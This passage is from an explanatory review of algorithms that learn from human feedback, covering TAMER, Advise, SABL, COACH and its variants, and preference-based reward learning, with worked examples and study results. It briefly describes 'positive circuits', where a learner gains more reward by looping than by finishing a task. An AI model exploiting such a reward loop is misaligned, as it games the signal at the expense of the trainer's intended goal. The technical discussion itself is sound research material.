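Adding up such signals would count the same future several times. Suppose reaching the house is worth 10, with no discounting and no penalty for walking. Every step on a three-step or four-step route then has a Q* of 10. A learner that adds them up gets 30 on the shorter route and 40 on the longer one, so it prefers the longer one. The extreme case is the positive reward cycle, which Knox and Stone call a "positive circuit" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

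TAMER doesn't need the trainer's numbers to be accurate. The agent takes the action that Ĥ ranks highest in each state, so Ĥ only has to match H on which action is best. A trainer would put the short path first whether they reported Q*, A*, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for anything else. This makes TAMER robust, but it also makes a TAMER agent's success weak evidence about which of these quantities its trainer had in mind.

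Knox and Stone also found that the agent usually needed no random exploration. If it keeps doing something the trainer dislikes, the trainer keeps punishing it until another action has higher predicted feedback. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action, since the agent may then never try it.

### Tetris, bowling and the four-second window

Nine people trained Knox and Stone's Tetris agents, and the results come from each person's third attempt. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. An earlier method that learned from the game's own score took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods ended up far better. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the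 agent further.

The car task gave a similar but less dramatic result. Agents trained by 19 people did better for the first five episodes than a standard reinforcement learner tuned for performance over 20 episodes, after which the standard learner caught up.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, which has a maximum score of 270. The network's input was two images, 51,200 numbers in all. Another network had learned to compress these to 100 numbers before the trainer began giving feedback. The agent also stored every signal, about 1,000 in a session, and learned from the stored signals repeatedly between new ones.

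Deep TAMER handles credit differently as well. For each recent action, it tries to minimise

c × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Suppose two actions share credit equally for a signal of +1, and the current predictions are 2 and 0. The original TAMER leaves the predictions unchanged because they average 1. Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards 1 because it treats the signal as a verdict on each action separately.

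Nine people each trained a bowling agent for 15 minutes, after a ten-minute practice session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time, and several deep reinforcement learning methods of the period scored between 35 and 70 after days of training. Game-playing records from 2017 are outdated, but the result is still interesting because it shows people teaching a skill beyond their own level. The comparison with the trainers is rough, since each trainer's score came from only two games.

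The bowling experiment also complicates the argument that trainers look ahead. Deep TAMER spread each signal evenly over actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, about 76 actions at 20 actions a second. Warnell and colleagues also tried a density from the 2009 paper that puts nearly all the credit on the last two seconds, and the agents did worse. This was probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, which took two to four seconds from the throw, and so judged the result at least as much as they predicted it. A four-second window can handle this delay only when the result arrives within four seconds. Knox and Stone had left tasks with delayed or hidden results for future work.

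Researchers still use TAMER. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied it to feedback from people's voices, with γ = 0 and a bell-shaped delay curve, and *GUIDE* (2024) used a version of Deep TAMER as a baseline in a study with 50 people. But TAMER may no longer be the best way to use live ratings. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), using the ratings directly as a frequent reward can give better performance on difficult visual tasks.

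### Counting labels as evidence

Once TAMER predicts +1 for an action, another +1 doesn't change the prediction. A learner that treats signals as noisy evidence, like the inferring learners in the virtual-dog experiments, becomes more confident with each one.

Policy shaping works this way. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise, in which the trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong". The model assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that each label is correct only with probability C, the trainer's consistency. The learner starts with even odds that an action is right. Each "right" label multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Only the difference Δ between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters:

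P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C = 0.8 and there are two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Seven "right" labels and five "wrong" ones give the same answer as two "right" labels alone. With C = 0.6, the same difference gives only 0.69, and at C = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

This formula treats each action separately, so several could be right. If only one can be, labels on the other actions count too, and the probability of each action is proportional to

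C^Δ × (1 − C)^(the sum of Δ over the other actions)

Suppose Δ is 2 for the long way round, 1 for the short path and −1 for the flowerbed. With C = 0.8, the dog gives the long way a probability of 79%, the short path 20% and the flowerbed 1%.

Advise then multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those the learner has estimated from the task's own rewards, which TAMER ignores. If the learner's experience favours one action over another by 7 to 3 but the labels favour the other by 16 to 1, the combined odds are 48 to 7 for the second action, a probability of 87%. A consistent trainer's influence grows automatically as the labels accumulate.

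Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards. The learners played 300 games of small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and a program gave the labels in place of the trainer. On a scale where 0 is a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when every action received a correct label, and the best of the other methods scored 0.58. In Frogger the scores were 0.45 and 0.16. When the program labelled only half the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise still scored highest in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 and one of the other methods scored 0.25.

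These tests favoured Advise because the program gave feedback exactly as Advise assumes, and because Advise received the true value of C while the competing methods kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. In practice, nobody knows C in advance, so *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates it separately for each trainer during training. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on Advise to learn from crowds.

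Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 people, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and marked moves as correct or bad. The researchers set C to 0.7 and measured the average score over 1,000 games of learning. On one board, learners scored 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On a harder board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413.

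The simulated teacher lost because it knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, while people accepted several good strategies. This supports the idea that people can judge actions usefully, but counts against the narrower assumption that they compare each action with a single target policy.

### What silence means

The teachers in the Pac-Man study said nothing about 30% of the moves, on average. TAMER and Advise both discard moments without feedback, although silence can be informative. For example, if an owner nearly always praises a dog for a good turn, silence probably means the turn was bad.

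In 2014 Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built a model of this called SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. The trainer first decides whether the action matches the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer withholds praise with probability μ⁺. If it seems wrong, the trainer withholds blame with probability μ⁻. This gives the following probabilities:

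| Signal | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Blame | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

A trainer who praises 30% of right actions, punishes 90% of wrong ones and never misjudges an action has μ⁺ = 0.7, μ⁻ = 0.1 and ε = 0. Silence is then seven times as likely after a right action (70%) as after a wrong one (10%). If the dog has four possible moves and no idea which is right, one silence raises the probability that the move it just made was right from 25% to 70%.

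This evidence is weaker if the trainer sometimes misjudges actions. With an error rate of ε = 0.1, silence has probability 0.64 after a right action and 0.16 after a wrong one, so it favours "right" by 4 to 1. Praise favours it by 9 to 1, so two silences, at 16 to 1, are stronger evidence than one word of praise. If the trainer instead praises 90% of right actions and punishes 30% of wrong ones, silence is evidence that the action was wrong.

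If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it gives the learner no information. Praise then multiplies the odds that the action is right by (1 − ε) / ε, which is the rule in Advise with C = 1 − ε.

The learner rarely knows the trainer's habits beforehand. An extended version, I-SABL, considers all values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ and gives more weight to those that fit the feedback so far. For each situation it then chooses the action with the highest score:

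α × (number of praises − number of blames) + β × (number of silences)

The weight β is positive if the trainer tends to stay silent after right actions and negative if the trainer tends to stay silent after wrong ones. I-SABL learns which tendency the trainer has from situations where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear.

### How people use silence

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had volunteers train an animated dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog had to run towards the correct edge of the screen. The researchers classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and to more than half of the wrong ones. In 125 sessions, trainers usually praised right actions and usually ignored wrong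 ones. In 93, they usually responded to both. In only six did they mostly punish wrong actions and ignore right ones, so trainers whose silence means "right" by 7 to 1 are rare.

These proportions depend heavily on who the trainers are. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where common advice is to reward good behaviour and ignore bad. Paid workers recruited online responded to both right and wrong actions in 446 of 519 sessions, and relied mainly on praise in 59. Showing them a robot instead of a dog made no significant difference, and neither did replacing a snake with a plain arrow.

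Algorithms that modelled the feedback as evidence learned faster. In the first study, 53% of sessions with SABL reached a completely correct policy, compared with 17% for a method similar to TAMER and 19% for one that counted silence as a reward of zero. But SABL's μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal in this study, so it learned nothing from silence. Its lead must have come from something else, perhaps from treating repeated signals as growing evidence. It also used only the last signal for each action, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other two methods added up all the signals.

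The second study is a better test of learning from silence. It compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL, and most of the participants were experienced dog trainers. I-SABL reached a completely correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

The Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues seems to contradict this. Learners did better if they took silence to mean "good", even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take it to mean "bad". However, the recorded moves were much better than random ones, and labelling them all "good" worked better than labelling them all "bad", so the learners may have gained just from copying what they saw. Telling people that silence would mean "good" made their feedback less useful, lowering the average score on the harder board from 413 to 371. Since the meaning of silence varies with the trainer and the task, inferring it seems safer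 than fixing it in advance.

### The assumption these models share

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that the learner's current policy doesn't affect the trainer's verdict on an action. Zhang and colleagues call such models "policy-independent". Under these models, trainers may make mistakes, respond late or say nothing. But if a trainer's goal has not changed, the same action in the same state should get the same distribution of signals, whether the learner is a beginner or an expert.

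It would count against this assumption if a trainer's feedback on an action changed because the learner's usual behaviour had changed. A change over time alone would not be enough, since people also get tired or revise their goals. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that H was "a moving target", because trainers would probably expect more from an agent as it improved. They had not tested this, but they chose a predictor that could adjust to new feedback.

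Other algorithms adjust less easily. Suppose an owner praises the long way round five times while the dog is still trampling the flowerbed. With C = 0.8, Advise then puts the odds that the long way is right at 1,024 to 1. If the owner's standards rise and the owner starts scolding the dog for going the long way, it takes five scoldings to bring the odds back to even. Deep TAMER keeps training on old signals it has stored, which should also slow its adjustment. *Pref-GUIDE* tries to avoid the problem by comparing ratings only within a short period, on the grounds that people's criteria change.

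Loftin and colleagues' data contain hints of such changes. In 6.9% of sessions in the first study, trainers mostly ignored wrong actions at first and later punished them. The researchers suggest that these trainers started to single out mistakes once the dog was mostly right. If so, the trainers were responding to the dog's habits, but the data can't rule out that they changed simply because time had passed.

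If people praise a second-best action at first but punish it as the learner improves, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue they do, no single value of H(s, a) can describe both responses. This would damage a fixed-verdict model much more than a gradual fall in praise for the best action, which could still have the highest prediction. The rat and Pac-Man experiments could not have revealed this change from praise to punishment either. The rat task had one right direction and three equally wrong ones, so it had no second-best action. In the Pac-Man study, people judged fixed recordings and had no learner to watch improve.

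## Does feedback depend on how the learner has been behaving?

In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether a learner's earlier behavior affects the feedback it gets. They had people judge the same second-best action by learners that had behaved differently beforehand.

### One step, three histories

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, moving left and then up. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided green.

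After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from −50 to 50 and started in the middle, at "do nothing". One side had labels for scolding and a mild electric shock, and the other had labels for praise and treats. Everyone trained the dog for three episodes from the same starting tile. The dog followed a script, so the participants' feedback had no effect on it.

In the first two episodes, one group saw a bad dog, another saw an alright dog and the third saw a good dog. In the last episode, every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues called the conditions improving, steady and degrading, and compared the feedback on the first step of the last episode. A fixed-verdict model predicts the same feedback from all three groups, because the state, action and task were the same.

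| Condition | First two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

The improving group differed significantly from the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between the improving and steady groups was 28 points, more than the standard deviation within either group. People who had watched their dog walk through the green tiles tended to praise a step that the other participants tended to scold.

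The evidence that the improving group's feedback was above zero is weaker. The difference from zero was significant in a one-sided test at p < 0.05 but would not have been in a two-sided one. The mean was also far below the median, so some people in this group must have scolded the dog. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

### How well the advantage formula fits

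Suppose trainers take the dog's first two episodes as its policy. A steady dog always steps left from the starting tile, so the advantage of stepping left is zero. The advantage should be positive for a dog that used to walk through the green tiles and negative for one that used to take the best route. The advantage model therefore predicts praise in the improving condition, nothing in the steady condition and the most blame in the degrading condition.

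Only the first of these predictions was correct. Feedback in the steady condition was clearly negative (p < 0.01), and average feedback in the degrading condition was 7.5 points higher than in the steady condition, though it was predicted to be lower. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't support the predicted order. Subtracting a constant from every prediction would correct the prediction for the steady condition but leave the order wrong.

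A cruder rule, that people blame a second-best step unless it improves on what the dog did before, fits these numbers at least as well. The optimal advantage A* predicts equal blame in all three conditions, and people did give roughly equal blame to dogs that had not been bad. In the virtual-dog experiments by Ho and colleagues, trainers were still praising the early steps along the path after a week of perfect behaviour, although the advantage of a step the dog always takes is zero. In both studies, part of the feedback seems to reflect a standard that does not change with the dog's behaviour.

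Trainers might also have judged the dog against what they expected of it by the third episode. The steady group had already had two chances to scold the dog for the detour, so it could have looked stubborn when it took the detour again. The degrading group might have forgiven a first mistake from a dog that had behaved well. Under this explanation, feedback would still depend on the learner's behaviour, but trainers would be comparing the dog with their forecast of its progress rather than with its past average. One measured step per person is too little data to test this.

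The exact formula is also hard for a trainer to apply, because it assumes that the dog returns to its usual policy after stepping left. Trainers in the improving group had never seen their bad dog on the tile to the left. If it was going to turn round there and cross the green tiles anyway, the step left only wasted time. To praise this step as an improvement, they had to assume that the dog's later behaviour had changed too.

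### Could tired trainers explain it?

Several earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Advantage feedback would produce this pattern, but so would fatigue, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. Their experiment largely avoids the problem because all three groups gave the crucial signal at the same point in training. Fatigue might make people give weaker signals, but it doesn't explain why one group would praise a step that another criticizes.

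In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested more directly what affects how often people give feedback. In their first experiment, 57 people gave feedback to a TAMER agent playing Tetris. Some knew that the agent was learning from them, and the others believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well.

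The second experiment, with 79 people, included agents that deliberately chose worse moves when their trainers gave feedback less often. If trainers give less feedback only because they are tired, worse moves should not make them give more. Across all trainers, these agents did not receive feedback significantly more or less often than agents that always chose the move they predicted to be best. Among trainers who had taught their agents to play reasonably well, the misbehaving agents received slightly more feedback, but the groups had only 10 and 16 people and the difference was marginal (p < 0.1). A trainer with fixed standards who comments mainly on mistakes would also give a misbehaving agent more feedback. The frequency of feedback is therefore poor evidence for either kind of model. The dog experiment is more informative because it measured whether people praised or blamed one particular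 step.

Another possible explanation for the dog experiment's results is that people praised the improving dog for responding to them, since it changed its route after two episodes of feedback. In that case, feedback would depend on what the trainer had already told the learner as well as on the learner's policy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people watch the first two episodes without giving feedback.

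### Three training strategies

The advantage model also has a practical argument in its favour. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three strategies based on behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences change behaviour:

- diminishing returns: praise a good action less as the learner adopts it;
- differential feedback: give stronger signals for larger improvements or deteriorations;
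- policy shaping: praise a second-best action while it is an improvement, and punish it later. (This has nothing to do with the algorithm of the same name by Griffith and colleagues.)

All three follow from A^π. At the junction by the flowerbed, the action values are 2 for the flowerbed, 6 for the long way and 10 for the short path. A trainer who reports advantages would give the following feedback at three stages of a dog's training.

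| How often the dog takes the flowerbed, long way and short path | Average value | Flowerbed | Long way | Short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 2.8 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0%, 20%, 80% | 9.2 | −7.2 | −3.2 | 0.8 |

The last column shows diminishing returns. If the dog takes an action with probability p, and its other choices have an average value of Q̄, then

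A^π(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q^π(s, a) − Q̄)

As p approaches 1, the feedback goes to zero. This saves the trainer work, and nobody has to declare that training is over.

Differential feedback appears in the rows, where better routes always get higher signals. The learner can tell from the size of the gaps between signals which mistakes matter most.

The long-way column shows policy shaping, because praise for the long way turns into blame as the dog improves. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback always gives the learner a direction for improvement, even when there are too many possible behaviours to search. A trainer who praised only the short path could not praise a dog that never took it.

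These strategies are advice on training, so they don't show that untrained people give feedback this way. But they are a reason to build learners that can use such feedback.

### Putting a person in place of the critic

A well-known family of reinforcement learning algorithms already learns from advantages. An actor-critic algorithm has two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much return to expect from each state. After every step, the critic calculates

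δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The TD error δ is positive if the step went better than expected. If the critic's estimates are correct, δ equals the advantage A^π(s, a) on average. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat actions with positive δ and less likely to repeat the others.

If people's feedback resembles the advantage, a person can do the critic's job. MacGlashan and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). Its mathematical basis is a result that Sutton and others published in 1999. Suppose a list of numbers θ determines the policy, and ρ is the policy's expected return from the start. The direction in which to change θ to increase ρ fastest is the policy gradient:

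∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. COACH doesn't calculate these sums. After each action, it makes one small change based on the trainer's feedback f:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The step size α is small. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner updating some actions more often because it tries them more often.

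Now suppose that the average feedback on an action is Q^π(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Leaving out α, the average change in state s is

Σ_a ∇π(s, a) [Q^π(s, a) − v(s)] = Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a) − v(s) × ∇ Σ_a π(s, a)

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the last term disappears. The average change therefore follows the policy gradient for any v(s), whether the feedback is the advantage (v(s) = V^π(s)) or the action value itself (v(s) = 0).

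In the simplest version of COACH, the learner stores a preference for each action, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its preference. The average change in a preference is then

α × π(s, a) × (feedback on this action − average feedback in this state)

If the dog at the junction takes each route a third of the time, the advantages are −4 for the flowerbed, 0 for the long way and 4 for the short path. On average, its preference for the flowerbed falls by 4α/3, its preference for the short path rises by 4α/3, and its preference for the long way stays the same. A bad-tempered owner whose signals are all 10 points lower would give −14, −10 and −6. The average signal is now −10, so the average changes are the same, and the dog still learns to take the short path even though it is scolded for every route. Individual updates become much noisier, though, because each scolding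 for the short path makes the dog less likely to take that path again, until it gets worse scoldings for the other routes.

This means the poor fit of the exact advantage formula in the dog experiment is not necessarily a problem for COACH. Trainers who scolded the steady dog may only have been using a higher standard, which would be a different v(s). COACH needs people's feedback to differ by the right amounts between actions in the same state. The dog experiment measured feedback on only one action, so it can't show whether people meet this condition.

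### What the trainer has to know

To report Q^π or A^π exactly, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, trainers have to estimate the policy by watching the learner act.

Some mistakes in this estimate are harmless. If the owner misjudges how often the dog takes each turn at the junction, she gets the average V^π(s) wrong, but this only changes v(s). Misjudging what the dog will do after the junction is worse. Suppose the dog always stops to dig on the short path, which lowers the path's value from 10 to 4. An owner who doesn't know this will praise the short path as if it were worth 10, teaching the dog to choose it over the long way, which is worth 6.

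People can easily misjudge how a learner's policy has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, analysed data from 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a small grid with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system offered a new policy that agreed better with the corrections but, as participants knew, was sometimes worse overall. When people saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, they identified the better policy in only 42.0% of the cases where the update had done harm. When the system instead chose a board on which the policies' scores differed most, they were right in 72.7% of such cases. Participants corrected the agent rather than praising or scolding it, so the study did not test COACH directly. Still, it suggests that trainers may overlook a decline if they only see the learner in familiar situations.

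### What two buttons leave out

The convergence argument also requires the size of the feedback to be correct up to a common scale factor. Many interfaces have only one button for praise and one for blame. If a trainer presses them according to the sign of the advantage, f is +1 or −1, and its average no longer equals Q^π(s, a) − v(s).

Suppose a dog can't tell four gates apart, so whatever it learns at one gate applies to all of them. At one gate, turning left is better than turning right by 10. At each of the other three, turning right is better by 1. If the dog turns left half the time and passes every gate equally often, the advantage of turning left is 5 at the first gate and −0.5 at each of the others. The four advantages add up to 3.5, so the dog should turn left more often. A trainer who reports only the signs gives +1 for turning left at the first gate and −1 at the other three,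 which teaches the dog to turn right.

Luck can cause the same problem if the trainer reacts to results. A shortcut might be better than usual by 1 nine times out of ten and worse by 20 the tenth time. It is worse on average, but a learner told only whether each result was better or worse than usual would be praised nine times for every scolding.

COACH may still work with two buttons, but the proof no longer applies. Some interfaces also let trainers express size by pressing a button several times, and then add up the presses. But people may not use numbers this carefully. *Learning Something from Nothing* recommends that robots treat human feedback as a category rather than a number, as SABL does with praise, blame and silence. If this is right, learners should not rely on the exact sizes that COACH's guarantee requires.

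### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose between moving forward, moving backward, turning either way and doing nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller.

Real trainers respond late and do not comment on every action, so the version for live use keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. At each step it makes two updates:

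e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The delay d was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The decay factor λ determines how far back a signal reaches. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so the credit for an action halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the credit took nearly four minutes to halve. Pressing +4 therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done since training began.

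The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one;
- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- driving to the cylinder.

For the last of these, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder. When the robot arrived, the trainer pressed +4, which rewarded the whole approach. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder with no ball in sight.

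TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It tended to forget earlier lessons when the trainer taught it new ones, and it could not assign credit to a long sequence of actions.

The trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback. The study therefore shows what COACH can do with a trainer who understands it, but not whether it suits ordinary people better than TAMER. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes action preferences directly, so its success does not test the convergence argument.

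### When praise makes TAMER unlearn

The researchers constructed a case that shows why diminishing returns can confuse TAMER. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw the ball and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first gave it many rapid reward presses for staying by the ball, and these added up to a large signal. The trainer then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

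TAMER had learned to predict a large signal for staying, and the signal from the single press was smaller than predicted. Suppose it predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If TAMER then receives a signal of 1 for staying and closes 60% of the gap, its prediction for staying falls to 2.6. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot moves. Under COACH, a positive signal always makes the action more likely, and the absence of a signal leaves the policy unchanged.

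Trainers who follow the advice to praise less as the learner improves are the most likely to cause this problem. A trainer who always praises with the same strength would not cause it.

COACH had a similar lead in a simulation when the feedback followed the advantage model. A program trained COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a grid with a row of cells to avoid, and repeated each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. With advantage feedback, 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. When most of the feedback marked actions as correct, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The advantage result may exaggerate TAMER's weakness, because the researchers used a simplified version that added up all the signals for each action instead of predicting them. In this version, early praise for a second-best action keeps counting in its favour long after the trainer has stopped praising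 it.

### When the trainer gives other kinds of feedback

COACH's guarantee assumes advantage-like feedback, but a designer can't know in advance what kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah and colleagues found that if the trainer reports immediate reward instead, COACH can settle on the wrong behaviour because it ignores the discount factor.

In their example, a learner can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for a reward of 10 followed by nothing. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. Given a long enough memory for past actions, COACH acts as if γ were 1 and goes left, even at γ = 0.5, where going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 10.

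Shah and colleagues proposed E-COACH (episodic COACH), a variant that multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ^t and does not let the eligibility trace fade. They proved that it converges under three kinds of feedback, but generally only to a policy that small changes can't improve or to a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero.

When the feedback is the reward, the trace credits each action with all the discounted rewards that follow it. On average, these add up to the action value, so E-COACH follows the policy gradient. When the feedback is the advantage, the trace credits each action with its own advantage and those of later actions. The later advantages average zero over the learner's own choices, so on average only the action's own advantage remains.

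The proof for correct-or-not feedback is that, with each 1 treated as a reward, the target policy collects the most reward. This assumes that the learner can keep earning 1s forever. In a task that ends at the goal, a far-sighted learner can again earn more from a positive reward cycle than from finishing. E-COACH learned well from correct-or-not feedback in Shah and colleagues' simulation, but the proof does not guarantee this for tasks that end.

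The factor γ^t also has a drawback in live training. At γ = 0.99 and 30 actions a second, a signal given ten seconds into an episode has only about 5% of the weight of one given at the start. Shah and colleagues accept that the original COACH should converge under advantage feedback, so E-COACH is mainly useful when the trainer may be giving another kind of feedback.

### Deep COACH and old praise

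The TurtleBot used hand-made features to recognise the ball and the cylinder. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a neural network that learns from screen images. They tested this version, Deep COACH, in Minecraft, where an agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room or patrol the room's edge.

Before the trainer gave any feedback, part of Deep COACH's network learned from 10,000 examples to compress images. The trainer then sent only +1 or −1, which Arumugam and colleagues treat as the direction of an update, not its size. Deep COACH stores each signal with up to ten of the steps before it and learns from the stored signals repeatedly. It also has a term that keeps action probabilities fairly even. The original COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback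 could change its behaviour.

Two of the authors trained the agents. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but on patrol it often stopped and sometimes got stuck turning back and forth. The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign of policy dependence. This is weak evidence, since the trainers knew the theory and most of their early signals corrected mistakes, which naturally became rarer as the agent learned.

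If feedback is policy-dependent, stored signals can go out of date while the agent is still learning from them. Praise for the long way is out of date once the dog has found the short path. Deep COACH adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to take a stored action, but it doesn't change the stored signal. If the memory holds old praise for the long way and recent, fainter praise for the short path, the two signals have different zero points and the learner can't compare them fairly.

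*Pref-GUIDE* offers a way round this without a model of how trainers' standards change, by comparing ratings given close together. It turns ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, into 45 comparisons, and treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the full range. A standard that drifts slowly is almost the same for both ratings in a pair, so it largely cancels out. The comparison still includes any difference in v(s) between the states in which the two actions took place.

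## What do people compare when they choose between two stretches of behaviour?

*Pref-GUIDE* turns ratings into comparisons after the trainer has given them, but a designer can also ask for comparisons directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised this approach with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their rater could pick the better of two short clips, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. Each clip shows a segment, written σ, a short run of states and actions. The algorithm counts a tie as half a vote for each segment and discards pairs the rater could not compare. It cannot observe the rewards the rater has in mind, so it has to infer them from the choices.

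### From scores to choices

Nearly all of these algorithms assume that the rater gives each segment a score, f(σ), and tends to pick the higher one. The logistic choice rule turns two scores into a probability:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = e^f(σ₁) / (e^f(σ₁) + e^f(σ₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−[f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)])

If the scores are equal, the rater picks each segment half the time. A lead of 1 raises the probability of picking the higher-scoring segment to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. This is the choice model of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β = 1. It is also called the Bradley-Terry model or the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

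The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function, works out the scores and adds up a penalty of −log P for every choice the rater made. A choice with a probability of 88% under the guess adds 0.13 to the total, and one with a probability of 12% adds 2.13. The algorithm then adjusts the guess to minimise the total, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

This rule depends only on the difference between the two segments' scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the prediction. The rater's mistakes are informative because they become rarer as the difference grows. If a rater prefers one segment to a second 73% of the time and to a third 98% of the time, the third must score about 3 points lower than the second.

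### Four scores for a segment

The rule doesn't specify what the score measures. The table gives four candidates, without discounting, for a segment from state s₀ to state sₙ.

| Score | Formula | What the rater needs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ | the rewards in the segment |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | A*(s₀, a₀) + … + A*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) | how far each action falls short of the best one |
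| Change in expected return | partial return + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀) | the best possible future from both ends |
| Bootstrapped return | partial return + V(sₙ) | what they expect to happen next |

Models usually assume that people compare the partial returns of the two segments. Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out the discount could amount to assuming that the rater doesn't care when things happen within a segment.

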